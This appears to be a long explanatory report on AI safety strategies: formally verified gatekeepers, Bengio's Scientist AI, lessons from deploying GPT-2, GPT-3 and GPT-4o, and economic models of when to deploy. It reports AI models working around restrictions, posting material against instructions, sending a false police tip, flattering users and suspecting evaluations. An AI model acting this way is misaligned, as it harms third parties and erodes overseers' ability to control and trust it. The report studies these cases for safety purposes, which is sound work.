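For an AI that controls an electricity grid, the specification might require the grid to return to its normal frequency after any one power station fails. The world model would describe the power stations, the lines and the demand. The verifier could use a Lyapunov function, which gives every state of the grid a number, like the height of a marble in a bowl. If the number always falls until the grid is back to normal, the grid must settle, as the marble does at the bottom. Ammann explains in *Safeguarded AI* that finding such a function for a neural network can be very hard, but checking one is far easier. An AI system can therefore search for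 the function while a small trusted program checks it, as in Lean.

The guarantee is only as good as the world model and the specification. If the model leaves out the possibility of two power stations failing together, the proof does not cover that case. A specification for a general assistant is even harder to get right. "Never harm anyone" would need formal definitions of both harm and causation, and Dalrymple and colleagues admit that neither is easy, although theoretical proposals exist. They suggest using several specifications at once, or learning a range of them from data. Ammann writes that as AI takes over the search for proofs, trust depends increasingly on the specifications and assumptions, so people have to examine those most carefully.

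Someone must also decide how much risk is acceptable. Dalrymple and colleagues would ideally leave this to public deliberation, and the British programme that grew out of their ideas includes work on the question for social scientists. In this case, building trustworthy systems creates work for people who study AI's effects on society rather than competing with them.

That programme, Safeguarded AI, belongs to Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) and runs from mid-2024 to the end of 2027. It originally aimed to use AI under mathematical guarantees in safety-critical industries, and so persuade governments and companies that powerful AI should act only through verified "gatekeepers". Ammann, who now directs the programme, wrote in May 2026 that timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely. ARIA had also moved £18 million meant for training specialised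 AI models into software tools for writing and checking proofs.

According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, the programme is spending £22 million of its £59 million on eight cybersecurity projects, including work on containing AI agents and protecting code on millions of Android devices. ARIA dropped a planned second phase on physical systems, but existing projects, such as one on pharmaceutical supply chains, will run to completion. Cybersecurity is a sensible place to start because formal verification has worked there before. In an earlier American programme, verified software withstood sustained attacks by testers on real systems, including a helicopter with people on board. However, the work needed to verify software grew steeply with its size, and AI may now be able to do most of that work.

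The Safeguarded AI programme now mainly verifies what AI systems produce, not the systems themselves. A verified barrier could stop a misbehaving agent from reaching the internet, which would be valuable, but it would not make the agent behave well.

### Scientist AI

Nobody can write a complete specification for many questions about safety, such as whether an agent's plan is likely to hurt someone. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of neural networks, wants to build an AI that answers such questions honestly because it has no stake in the answer. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) introduced this "Scientist AI", partly as a tool for building more capable AI safely. Bengio founded LawZero, a non-profit in Montreal, to develop it.

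In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) propose a design that would change both pretraining and post-training. They argue that current training methods give models goals that nobody specified. A model that learns to imitate human writing in pretraining may also learn to imitate human drives, such as self-preservation. Post-training then rewards it for answers that people like, which encourages flattery and possibly deception.

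Scientist AI would first sort its data into facts and claims. It would accept as facts only things like direct measurements, completed computations and proofs. A language model trained on a thousand web pages praising a cold remedy learns to write similar praise. Scientist AI would instead record each page's claim with its source and date, and separately estimate whether the remedy works.

Its central component, the Predictor, would learn to estimate how probable a statement is, given a starting estimate and all the data. Suppose the starting estimate is a 10% chance that the remedy works, and a trial then finds a benefit. If this result has an 80% chance of occurring when the remedy works and a 5% chance when it does not, the probability that it works rises to 0.08 / (0.08 + 0.045), or 64%. The thousand web pages leave it at 64% if the sellers would have written them whether or not the remedy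 works. For harder questions, another component would propose intermediate steps, such as the outline of an argument, and the Predictor would estimate how likely each one is. People could then inspect the reasoning.

Ordinary software, which people can audit, would control how the predictions are used. Before releasing an answer, it would use the Predictor to estimate how much the answer would raise the risk of harm compared with giving no answer, and would withhold the answer if the increase was too large.

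The most important rule is that training must never reward the Predictor for what its predictions cause. A system rewarded whenever its forecasts come true could learn to announce that a bank is about to fail, because frightened customers would withdraw their money and make the forecast correct. The Predictor would learn only from a fixed set of past data, so it would not be rewarded for causing a bank run. The rule also forbids developers to choose between versions of the Predictor by how well they perform in use, which is a common way to improve a product.

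Bengio and colleagues prove a limit on the chance that training produces a dangerous Predictor:

probability of a dangerous Predictor ≤ C × R

If all possible Predictors were grouped by how well they fit the training data, R would be the largest share of dangerous ones in any group, before training favours some over others. C is the most that training could multiply that share. If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the chance would be at most one in a million. They argue that R is tiny because serious harm would require the Predictor to underestimate danger in a coordinated way across many questions, and that C is small because training never rewards harm.

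But nobody has measured R or C for a real system, so the proof does not yet give an actual probability. The argument for a tiny R is also less convincing if errors have a common cause, because a single mistaken belief could make the Predictor underestimate danger in hundreds of answers. Bengio and colleagues exclude several other risks from the argument, including mistakes caused by too little data, deliberate misuse, and risks from agents built on top of the Predictor. They also list what a method for sorting facts from claims must achieve, but they have not finished developing one.

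In LawZero's description of the design, a neutral estimator checks a generator's output, much as Lean checks a language model's proofs. Lean applies fixed rules of logic, whereas Scientist AI's estimator is itself a trained network and can be wrong. That risk comes with handling questions that have no formal answer.

Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*, a favourable account from November 2026, reports that LawZero plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027. These will first monitor other companies' AI systems, such as Claude and Gemini, and block actions that seem too likely to cause harm.

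### The case for improving current designs

People who would rather improve current designs can point out that all these alternatives now depend on those designs. Language models write the proofs that Lean checks. Scientist AI will start as a guard for existing models. LawZero has also experimented on openly available language models and found that they could often detect when researchers had disturbed their internal activity.

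Safeguarded AI is the clearest example. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explains that the programme was about to choose a team to train specialised models. It cancelled the competition because leading models were improving so fast that many of the necessary abilities would probably "come online soon by default". Work on scaling up current designs had saved a rival programme millions of pounds. Dalrymple also expects the programme to help AI companies, because they can train their next models on its tools, and a proof checker is much harder to fool than a set of tests.

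Current designs also have a head start. Companies will release several more generations of them before anyone knows whether Scientist AI works, and any method that makes those models more dependable helps people immediately. A new design would have new faults that researchers would have to discover.

Bengio would answer that the training method itself is at fault, so improvements that rely on it cannot fix the problem. If rewarding approval teaches models to pursue hidden goals, a more capable model may hide them better, and its test scores would still go up. The disagreement depends largely on whether developers can detect such goals. If they can, they can correct the goals and keep the current designs. Otherwise, the danger might grow unnoticed through years of apparent progress, and an independent design would be very valuable even if it arrived late.

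### The cost of starting again

LawZero began with $40 million from philanthropists. In September 2026 it announced up to C$300 million more from the Canadian and German governments (LawZero, 2026). *Yoshua Bengio’s LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany* (2026) reports that the money will help pay for researchers, an office in Berlin and dedicated computing infrastructure in Canada. The chipmaker Nvidia has also donated computing resources. This funding is large for a non-profit laboratory, but at the rate Gan reports for the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic spends more than that on compute and infrastructure every five days.

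Reusing an existing language model would save much of the expense, but that model would already have learned to imitate people, which Scientist AI is supposed to avoid. The safety argument also assumes that training starts from a randomly initialized network, so LawZero would need a new argument for a model that has already been trained.

A guard must also improve roughly as fast as the systems it monitors, because judging whether a plan is dangerous requires working out what it would do. A guard that falls behind could miss dangers or block so much harmless work that customers switch it off.

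Researchers can run small tests of a new design before funders pay for a full-sized system. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) mentions experiments that would test the assumptions behind its safety argument. Researchers could, for example, train a small Predictor and a language model of the same size on the same data, then compare how often each is confidently wrong or tells users what they want to hear. If the Predictor clearly did better, that would be the first direct evidence that work on current designs is taking effort away from a better one.

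## What does deployment teach that laboratory work cannot?

Small laboratory tests can compare a new design with an old one, but they can't show what happens once millions of people use either. Testers can only check for the faults they think of. Supporters of iterative deployment, which means releasing systems in stages and learning from each release before the next, believe that what developers learn from use makes later systems safer. The evidence supports them on two points: use exposes faults that testers missed, and the same product can help one group of people and harm another. But much of this evidence comes from restricted releases, internal use and controlled trials, so a company can often learn these things without launching to everyone.

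### The staged release of GPT-2

In February 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could continue almost any passage of text. According to The Decoder, the company held back the full version at first because it feared that people would use such models to produce deceptive, biased or abusive text at scale. That month it released only a small version with 124 million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). It released versions with 355 million in May and 774 million in August, then the full model, with about 1.5 billion, in November.

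Outside researchers studied GPT-2 between releases. Sarah Kreps and Miles McCain of Cornell University showed people news articles written by the model. A person had first picked out some of the better samples, as a propagandist would. OpenAI reported in August that 72% of one group found the articles credible, compared with 83% for real New York Times articles. In a later Cornell survey, the three larger versions of GPT-2 scored 6.07, 6.72 and 6.91 out of 10 for credibility. The full model was hardly more convincing than the version already in circulation, which made OpenAI more inclined to release it.

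OpenAI also built a detector that recognised about 95% of the full model's output. Suppose machines write 1% of a million posts and the detector is right 95% of the time about both human and machine writing. It catches 9,500 of the 10,000 machine-written posts but also flags 49,500 human ones, so people wrote more than four in five of the flagged posts. The company thought a usable detector would need an accuracy of 99.9% or more.

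By November, OpenAI had seen "no strong evidence of misuse", but it had limited ability to detect misuse because anyone could download the smaller versions of GPT-2 and run them privately. Holding back the full model also gained only a little time, since more than five groups had told the company by August that they had replicated GPT-2.

Most of what OpenAI learned from GPT-2 came from studies by partners who had access to the full model before the public did. So GPT-2 is better evidence for giving outside researchers early access than for public release.

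OpenAI later described the episode differently in *How we think about safety and alignment* (March 2025), which contrasts two views of AI progress. On the first view, AI will one day jump from toy problems to transforming the world. Developers can then learn little about the systems after the jump from those before it, and can practise only by treating weak systems as if they were dangerous. OpenAI wrote that it had treated GPT-2 this way, with "outsized caution". On the second view, AI improves step by step, so each system resembles the next and lessons carry over. OpenAI now takes this view and concludes that "deployment aids rather than opposes safety".

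Fortune (2025) reported that Miles Brundage, who used to lead policy research at OpenAI, accused the company of rewriting its history. He argued that the gradual release of GPT-2 was already iterative deployment. The timeline supports him. In 2019, OpenAI released a small model, studied it, and then released a larger one, so caution and learning from use were parts of the same plan.

Zvi Mowshowitz's more basic objection, in *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*, is that a safeguard can stop working from one model to the next even if progress is smooth. He also warned that a company that waits for visible harm before responding to exponential growth will respond too late. If a harm doubles every four months and a remedy takes a year, the harm will be eight times as large when the remedy arrives.

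### What GPT-3's customers did

In June 2020, OpenAI began letting outside developers use GPT-3 by sending text to the company's computers, which returned the model's reply. OpenAI could therefore watch for misuse and cut people off, which it could not do with GPT-2.

OpenAI's *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022) describes how much the misuse of GPT-3 differed from what the company had expected. OpenAI had prepared mainly for political disinformation and malicious software. It had capped the length of the model's output because earlier propagandists had written long misleading articles. When it let a few customers generate longer texts, it found that the cap made little difference to how often people broke the rules, and it came to suspect that short posts that spread misleading content were the greater risk. It stopped hundreds of people and groups from misusing GPT-3,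 many of whom were using it for purposes the company had not foreseen or had thought rare, such as advertising dubious medical products and acting out racist fantasies.

Existing academic tests often failed to reflect these problems. Some used multiple-choice questions even though customers were asking the model to write, and others measured only one narrow kind of bias. OpenAI therefore built new tests and used some of them to filter the training data for later models.

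Customers also overwhelmingly preferred InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 trained to follow the user's intentions, to the original model. OpenAI had developed InstructGPT for alignment research, not for sale. So OpenAI learned from deployment that at least some reliability work pays for itself.

OpenAI sells access to its models, so it had an interest in finding that selling access is good for safety. It could also count only the misuse it caught. A competent disinformation team hides better than someone advertising miracle cures, so the spam may have been easier to find rather than more common or more harmful. The failure of the length limit is more convincing evidence, because the company made a specific prediction and then tested it on real customers.

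### Aircraft and Linux

The best-known analogy for iterative deployment comes from the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who said in a November 2025 interview that he could think of no other field in which engineers had made a product safer mostly by thinking about how to make it safe. Aeroplanes crash far less often per mile than they did decades ago, and bugs are much harder to find in Linux, the free operating system that runs most web servers. Patel attributes these improvements to people using the systems, noticing failures and correcting them.

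Aviation also became safe because regulators have to certify an airliner before it carries passengers. In American and European practice, each possible catastrophic failure should happen no more than about once per billion flight hours. When regulators devised this limit, airliners had roughly one serious accident per million flight hours, and about a tenth of those were due to faults in the aircraft's systems, or one per 10 million hours. The regulators assumed that an airliner has about 100 possible catastrophic failures and divided that allowance equally among them, which gives one per billion hours for each.

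Nobody can check a failure rate of one per billion hours by flying, since a billion hours is about 114,000 years. Engineers calculate it from the failure rates of the parts. If each of two independent systems fails once per 100,000 hours, both will fail in the same hour about once per 10 billion hours. The rates for the parts come largely from earlier aircraft in service, so certifying a new aircraft before it is deployed depends on the deployment of earlier ones.

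Certification can also miss faults. Regulators approved the Boeing 737 MAX even though one faulty sensor could make its software repeatedly push the nose down. Two crashes, in October 2018 and March 2019, killed 346 people. Airlines kept flying the plane after the first crash exposed the fault and stopped only after the second, which shows that deployment can reveal a problem without anyone acting on it in time.

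Language models lack much of what makes this system work. Engineers cannot add up failure rates for the parts of a neural network, and two copies of the same model are far from independent. After an air crash, official investigators recover the flight recorders and publish what they find, whereas an AI company usually investigates itself. The comparison with Linux has a similar weakness. A programmer can read the faulty line, change it and confirm that the bug is gone, but developers who retrain a model to remove one fault may introduce another. The aviation example supports combining strict testing before release with learning afterwards, rather than leaving the testing to users.

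### Sutskever's change of view

Patel was interviewing Ilya Sutskever, whose company, Safe Superintelligence (SSI), had been the clearest example of the opposite approach since June 2024. SSI's founding statement, *Superintelligence is within reach*, promises "one goal and one product": a safe superintelligence, meaning an AI far more capable than people. The company planned to sell nothing until it had built one.

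When Patel asked whether this was still the plan, Sutskever said "maybe". His case for it was that a company that stays out of the market can concentrate on research until it is ready, without having to join a rat race and make difficult trade-offs.

Sutskever said the plan might change because superintelligence might take a long time, and because he saw great value in powerful AI being out in the world where people can see it. He said that reading an essay about what AI will do is nothing like watching an AI do it, and that even most people who work on AI cannot imagine much more powerful systems. Over the past year he had therefore come to put more weight on "AI being deployed incrementally and in advance". He predicted that once AI begins to feel powerful, AI companies will become "much more paranoid" about safety, and governments and the public will want to act.

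Patel thinks deployment reveals faults for engineers to fix, whereas Sutskever mainly thinks it changes people's minds. If he is right, a release could be useful even if the model worked perfectly and its developer learned nothing from it.

He also said that even a company going straight to superintelligence would release it gradually. He imagined the first version as something like a very bright, eager 15-year-old who knows little and learns each job by doing it. A system that keeps learning after deployment may later behave in ways that nobody could have tested before release.

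SSI has not visibly changed course. NVIDIA (2026) still called it a "straight-shot" lab in July, when announcing an investment in SSI and a supply of hardware that would increase SSI's computing power about tenfold. An investor said that a model would come out in August, but none did. According to FutureSearch's *When Will Safe Superintelligence Release a Model?* (2026), the company had raised about $8 billion and employed roughly 50 people, yet by 25 November it had published no model, product or paper. This does not prove that Sutskever has abandoned his new view, since he had said only that it might affect the company's plans. But SSI also promised to keep its safety work ahead of its models' capabilities, and outsiders have no evidence by which to judge whether it is doing so.

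### GPT-4o's flattery

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the standard model in ChatGPT, and had to withdraw it within days. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company's own account, describes how it tested the update before release. Automated tests measured maths, coding and conversation, and safety tests looked for harmful answers and dangerous abilities. Experienced staff tried the model by hand, and a small share of users received it in an A/B test, which compares how two groups react to different versions.

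The update did well in automated tests, and the users liked it. Some staff who tried it felt its behaviour was slightly off, but no test in the release process measured sycophancy, so they had no figures to support their impression. OpenAI relied on the test results and the users' approval, and completed the launch on 25 April.

Users soon posted examples of the model praising terrible ideas. OpenAI wrote that the update also validated people's doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged them to act on impulse. On 27 April the company changed the model's standing instructions in ChatGPT, and the next day it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. About 500 million people used ChatGPT each week at the time.

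OpenAI thinks that several changes to the training combined to cause the problem. One was a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings during deployment. People tend to approve of replies that agree with them, so training on their ratings can encourage flattery. The new reward also weakened another that had been holding flattery in check.

A laboratory could have caught this fault. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma et al., 2023) had already measured sycophancy in five AI assistants and shown that human ratings encourage it. OpenAI was doing its own research on sycophancy but had not made that research part of its release process. The company says it learned from use how much the fault mattered, because many more people were asking ChatGPT for deeply personal advice than a year earlier. It promised to add tests for sycophancy and to treat it as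 a reason to block a launch.

### Learning from a release inside the company

OpenAI learned a similar lesson in 2026 without a public launch, when it gave some of its staff access to a model that can work alone for very long periods. Earlier models usually stopped when they met a restriction and went back to the user, but this one often kept looking for a way around it. In some cases each step looked acceptable, but together the steps led toward an outcome nobody would have approved.

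OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) says that existing tests had not captured this behaviour. The company suspended access, built new tests from the incidents, trained the model to remember its instructions for longer, and added a monitor that reviews the whole sequence of actions and can pause the work. It then replayed a small set of the situations where the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be low in severity. When it published the account in July, it had seen no serious evasion in the several weeks since restoring access.

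Several weeks is a short time, the replay was small, and OpenAI graded its own results. But the episode is good evidence that a fixed set of tests will miss some problems, because working for longer had changed how the model behaved. It also shows that a few hundred or a few thousand supervised users may be enough to expose a serious fault, depending on how often it occurs.

### Effects that depend on how people use a system

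Some of what deployment teaches concerns people more than software. Three trials of AI tutors in 2026 had very different results:

| Trial | Setting | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | Sierra Leone, eight weeks of use led by teachers | Maths scores rose by 0.26 standard deviations |
| Oreopoulos and Low | 18 middle schools in Tennessee | Small gains, similar to those without the AI tutor |
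| Liu and colleagues | 30 instructors at a US university | Final grades fell by 0.37 standard deviations |

A standard deviation measures how widely students' results are spread. If results follow a bell curve, a gain of 0.26 standard deviations moves an average student from the middle of the class to ahead of about 60% of it, while a loss of 0.37 leaves them ahead of only about 36%.

Google DeepMind's *Measuring the impact of learning with AI in Sierra Leone* (2026) found that students using an AI tutor made gains equal to more than a year of typical progress, with the stronger students gaining most. Google DeepMind also makes the tutor, so an independent repeat of the trial would be useful. In Tennessee, pupils already had the Khan Academy learning website, but *One Click Away* (Oreopoulos and Low, 2026) found that they seldom used the AI tutor that came with it. *The Effects of Course-Integrated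 AI Tutoring* (Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared sections of the same course, so the fall in grades among students with the tutor is not simply due to their taking harder subjects.

The trials differ in the tutor, the students' age, the teacher's role and the measure of success, so nobody can tell from them which difference mattered. They do show that the quality of the software does not determine how much students learn. Developers who test only a tutor's explanations may not discover that students won't open it.

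All three were randomised trials with a limited number of students. A school system can learn from trials like these before it buys a tutor for every classroom. It would learn much less by buying the tutors first, because it would then have no comparable group of students without one.

The Stanford audit of hiring software, which Stanford HAI calls the first large-scale study of such algorithms in actual use, shows that when many organisations use the same product, it can reject the same person everywhere. If ten employers each reject half of their applicants independently, about one applicant in a thousand will fail at all ten. If all ten use identical software with identical settings, the same half of the applicants will fail every time. The employers in the audit each had their own classifier, so they were somewhere between these extremes, and only records from many employers could show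 where.

A laboratory test of one classifier, however thorough, would miss this. It could find racial disparities, but only in a sample of people the testers chose, and the real figures depend on who applies for the job.

### Tests that reach the outside world

Laboratory work can affect the world outside the laboratory, so it is not fully separate from deployment. In October 2026, Anthropic disclosed in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, including some run by US government agencies, during tests and the company's own use of the model. In most cases, Claude met a restriction and worked around it instead of stopping.

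In one test in July, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The police system marked the tip as spam, so no detective appears to have wasted time on it. The police still called Anthropic's two-month delay in detecting and reporting the incident "unacceptable". Anthropic described the overall impact as minimal and suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

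OpenAI's long-running model had similarly posted a research result on a public website against its instructions. The company quickly took the post down, but other people had already used the method in their own work.

These incidents weaken the idea that a company avoids outside risk by not releasing a model, since neither involved a customer. They also make realistic testing harder. An agent that will search the web on behalf of customers behaves most naturally when tested on the real web, but its mistakes there have real consequences. Anthropic can build imitation websites, which are safer, but the model may notice that they are fake.

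### What it costs to learn from failures

If a fault occurs with probability p each time someone uses a system, the chance that it occurs at least once in n uses is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If a rare fault affects a fraction p of uses, the chance of seeing it at least once reaches 95% after about 3/p uses. Anyone who relies on use to reveal the fault should therefore expect it to occur about three times before they can be 95% sure of having seen it, whether it affects one use in a thousand or one in a billion. If people notice only one occurrence in ten, the expected number rises to 30.

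Three bad refunds are a small loss if they reveal a fault in a customer-service agent. Losing three lives to find a fault is far worse, and aviation has sometimes learned from accidents that killed many more people. If one failure could start a pandemic or disable a country's power grid, it makes no sense to wait for it to happen, and the developer must find the fault through tests, theory or lesser failures that resemble it. Near misses can help, as when OpenAI's staff saw a model evade restrictions in harmless tasks.

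Some releases also cannot be undone. OpenAI could withdraw its GPT-4o update because the model ran on OpenAI's own computers. But once a company publishes a model's weights, as OpenAI did with GPT-2, people can keep their copies whatever anyone learns later. OpenAI accepts that some future models may be too risky for general release, and says it might limit them to trusted users or controlled settings, or release only their outputs.

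Slow harms are difficult to study for a different reason, which is that the evidence can take months or years to gather. The flattering version of GPT-4o was in use for about four days, which was long enough for people to notice its tone but not to show what months of flattery do to someone. Companies now replace their models every few months, so a two-year study of whether pupils lose the habit of working things out would describe a product that no longer exists. The hiring audit covered decisions made from 2018 to 2022, and its results appeared in 2026. In the meantime, rejected applicants had no way of knowing that the same software had turned them down elsewhere.

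In *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, a conversation between the AI researchers Ajeya Cotra and Arvind Narayanan, Cotra describes two ways the need to learn from real failures slows AI down. Developers have to wait for the failures to happen, and people may not want to be test subjects while the developers fix the bugs. Unlike customers, the Philadelphia police and the job applicants had no chance to refuse.

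Even when a company sees its AI fail, people outside the company may not learn from the failure. AI companies hold the records of use, which is partly why outside researchers have published little about deployed systems. OpenAI has learned a good deal from deployment, but nearly everything others know about the faults in GPT-3, GPT-4o and its long-running model comes from what the company chose to publish.

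### When a model suspects a test

Testers have a further problem if the model can tell it is being tested. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that examines advanced models, tested a version of Claude Mythos 5.2 before its release. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that in 96% of cases the model considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation.

A model may consider the possibility without believing it, and even a model that believes it may behave no differently. But the figure leaves very few cases for comparison. In 1,000 test scenarios, only about 40 would be free of suspicion. If the model misbehaved in 2% of such cases, testers would have a 45% chance of seeing no misbehaviour in any of the 40. They could easily conclude that the model was safe when it had behaved well only because it suspected a test.

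If a model acts differently when it suspects a test, supporters of deployment can argue strongly that ordinary use is the best place to find out how it really behaves. But a model could also suspect a test while working for a real customer, and it might hide its misbehaviour from the customer too.

People who want companies to wait can draw the opposite conclusion from the same figure. A developer decides to release a model largely because it has passed its tests. If suspicion makes those tests less informative, the developer knows less about what it is releasing, and the first real evidence of bad behaviour would be actual harm.

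The finding makes test results less trustworthy without making deployment any safer, so both sides have a reason to want better tests. Interpretability researchers can try to suppress a model's internal signs of suspicion and see whether its behaviour changes. Testers can also build scenarios from records of real work, as OpenAI did when it replayed the failures of its long-running model. Such scenarios should be harder to recognise as tests, but they require records of a similar model doing real work, which a company has only if it has let people use its models.

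## When should deployment wait for safety research?

Releasing a system early brings its benefits sooner and may expose faults that testers would miss, while waiting gives researchers time to catch faults before they hurt anyone. Economists who have modelled this choice give very different advice, from spreading the adoption of AI over half a century to adopting it at once. They disagree mostly because they make different assumptions about whether people can undo a release, whether anyone can learn about the dangers without one, and what rivals will do. The models are useful for working out how the answer depends on these assumptions, but not for estimating how dangerous AI is.

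### A worked example

The numbers in this illustration are invented. A company has an AI system that would be worth 10 to society in each of two periods. There is a 20% chance that the system has a flaw, which would cause H in harm to society in each period of use.

If the company deploys now, the first period is worth 10 − 0.2H on average. Using the system reveals any flaw, and the company then withdraws it if there is one. That leaves an 80% chance of another 10 in the second period, so the expected total is 18 − 0.2H.

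If the company waits for one period while researchers look for the flaw, society gets no benefit in that period. Suppose the research catches half of all flaws. There is then a 10% chance that the researchers find a flaw and the company drops the system. The company deploys in the other 90% of cases, but in 10% of all cases it deploys a system with a flaw the researchers missed. Waiting is therefore worth 9 − 0.1H, and deploying now is better as long as H is below 90.

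The company could also never deploy, which is worth 0. The table shows which choice is best under different assumptions.

| Does the harm stop after withdrawal? | Flaws that research catches | Value of deploying now | Value of waiting | Deploying now is best if H is | Waiting is best if H is |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 50% | 18 − 0.2H | 9 − 0.1H | below 90 | never |
| No, it recurs | 50% | 18 − 0.4H | 9 − 0.1H | below 30 | 30 to 90 |
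| Yes | 90% | 18 − 0.2H | 8.2 − 0.02H | below about 54 | 54 to 410 |
| No, it recurs | 90% | 18 − 0.4H | 8.2 − 0.02H | below about 26 | 26 to 410 |

In the top row, waiting is never the best choice. Deploying now and waiting are both worth 0 when H is 90, and if the flaw is worse than that, the company should not deploy at all. If research misses half of all flaws, it leaves too much doubt to justify releasing a product that could do so much harm. Waiting is worthwhile if the harm outlasts the product or if the research is good.

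The value of waiting also depends on whether anyone does the research. If nobody looks for the flaw, waiting is worth 10 − 0.2H, which is 8 less than deploying now for any H.

A small release can be better than either a full release or waiting for research. Suppose the company gives the system to 10% of users in the first period, which is enough to reveal any flaw, and withdrawing it stops the harm. The pilot is then worth 9 − 0.02H, which is more than waiting for research that catches half of flaws, and more than a full release once H is above 50. But if the pilot has only a 10% chance of revealing the flaw, it is worth 10.8 − 0.2H, which is always less than a full release. So a pilot is a good compromise when flaws show up quickly among a few users, but not when they are rare.

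### If time reveals the risks

Acemoglu and Lensman (2023), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, modelled an economy in which each industry can switch to a new technology that improves faster than the old one but may lead to a disaster. A disaster would damage the industries using the technology, and some of them could not switch back. They suggest that schools, for example, might be unable to remove language models even once the models were clearly harming pupils' learning. In the model, nobody knows at the outset whether a disaster is coming, but each year without one makes it less likely.

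In one numerical example, the technology has a 20% chance of being the disastrous kind, in which case the disaster arrives after 20 years on average. The probability that a disaster is still to come falls to about 8% after 20 years without one, and to about 3% after 40. The example also assumes that half of the industries using the technology would be unable to stop using it, and that the damage would be between one and five times what each industry produces.

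The best plan is then to start with the industries where a disaster would do the least damage and add the others as the probability of one falls. Adoption starts slowly, speeds up later, and takes about 40 years to reach every industry if the new technology grows by 2.6% a year and the old one by 2%.

If the new technology grows by 3.8% a year instead, full adoption should take almost 60 years. Acemoglu and Lensman assume that a more capable technology does more damage when it goes wrong, so a better technology should spread more slowly. Faster growth also makes the distant future more valuable, so losing a few years at the start matters less than avoiding a permanent loss.

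Private companies would adopt the technology too early because they bear only part of the damage. They might also adopt it in the wrong industries first. For example, a social media company could profit from AI-generated disinformation that was disastrous for democracy. A government could correct this with a separate tax for each industry, but it would need to know the likely damage in each one. Acemoglu and Lensman show that a simpler rule can also improve on no regulation. The rule lets low-risk industries adopt the technology freely and bans it in the others until a set date.

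All this depends on people learning about the danger at the same speed whether one industry uses the technology or all of them do. Acemoglu and Lensman assume this mostly for simplicity, and they acknowledge that early adoption might speed up learning or add to the risk. The assumption fits misuse that experts can foresee by studying the technology, but not the faults that OpenAI found only when customers used GPT-3.

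### If use reveals the risks

*How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (Gans, 2024) makes the opposite assumption and reaches nearly the opposite conclusion. (Joshua Gans is a different economist from Gan, whose model of computing power comes later.) In his two-period model, full adoption brings a benefit b in each period. With probability μ, the technology is harmful and also does damage d, which is larger than b. If it is harmful, the chance of finding out in the first period equals the share of users who adopt it, so a release to a tenth of users has a 10% chance of revealing the harm.

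If people can undo adoption, the expected value of adopting fully at once is

b − μd + δ(1 − μ)b

where δ is how much the second period counts compared with the first. This is positive when μ is below (1 + δ)b / (d + δb). (The conference draft has a minus sign in the denominator, which does not follow from the expression above.) With the numbers from the worked example and δ = 1, society should adopt fully as long as the damage is below 90, as before.

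Early adoption can be worthwhile even if society expects to lose by it at first, because it reveals whether the technology is harmful. If the damage is 70, the first period is worth 10 − 14, or −4, on average. With the information gained, the second period is worth 8 on average, for a total of 4.

If people cannot scale adoption back, the same information comes too late to help much. With the example's numbers, full adoption at once is then best only if the damage is 30 or less. If the damage is 50, full adoption and no adoption in the first period are both worth 0 on average, while half-scale adoption is worth 2. Half-scale adoption has a fair chance of revealing the harm and leaves society stuck with only half of it.

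Gans compares both ways of learning with what society would do if it could not learn at all. An optimist here is someone who expects the technology to do more good than harm, and a pessimist expects the reverse.

| | People can undo adoption | People cannot undo adoption |
|---|---|---|
| Use reveals harm | Adopt faster | Optimists adopt more slowly, pessimists may adopt faster |
| Laboratory research reveals harm | No change | Optimists adopt more slowly, pessimists do not change |

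Laboratory research works well for products such as drugs and building materials, which behave much the same in the laboratory as outside it. Gans expects it to work less well when a product's effects depend on how people respond. A short study might find that AI makes school assessment harder and demotivates students, but miss the benefits of personal tuition over several years. It could also miss the harm done by a social media algorithm that seems harmless at first.

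This argument for early adoption depends on the assumption that full use reveals any harm by the end of the first period. A company might deploy widely and still learn little because it kept poor records or because the harm took years to appear.

Finding out that an AI system causes harm also helps only if there is a better system to switch to. Gans points to nuclear power, where early choices based on military needs locked the industry into reactor designs that may have been less safe and efficient than the alternatives. He therefore recommends funding several AI architectures even while one dominates the market. If he is right, research on new designs makes learning from deployment more valuable, and a society that deploys early has more reason to fund the alternatives Marcus and Davis wanted.

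### A speed limit that adapts

Both kinds of learning happen in practice, and regulators usually know less than the company they regulate. *Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) looks for a rule that would still work well under these conditions. In their model, a company can expand a technology but never shrink it. The company is also more willing to take risks than society is, because it escapes some of the harm or gets a disproportionate share of the gains.

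One proposal is to limit how widely a company can deploy a technology and to adjust the limit as evidence comes in. At each date, the regulator works out how far it would expand the technology if it made the decision itself, given what it knows so far, and forbids the company to go further. For example, it might allow an AI system in 10% of hospitals this year, then raise the limit to 40% next year if serious errors turn out to be rare, or leave it at 10% if they are common. Below the limit, the company chooses how widely to deploy and pays no tax.

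Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that no other rule gives society a better guaranteed result than the limit on deployment speed, whatever the company privately knows and however willing it is to take risks, within the range they consider. A company that goes slower than the limit must have a reason, such as a worrying internal test. Because the company is more willing to take risks than society is, anything that makes it hold back would make society hold back too. The limit therefore prevents recklessness while still letting the company act on what it knows.

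Of the rules with this guarantee, the speed limit is also the only one the regulator would never have reason to replace partway through. This matters because a company that expects the regulator to give in later may behave differently now.

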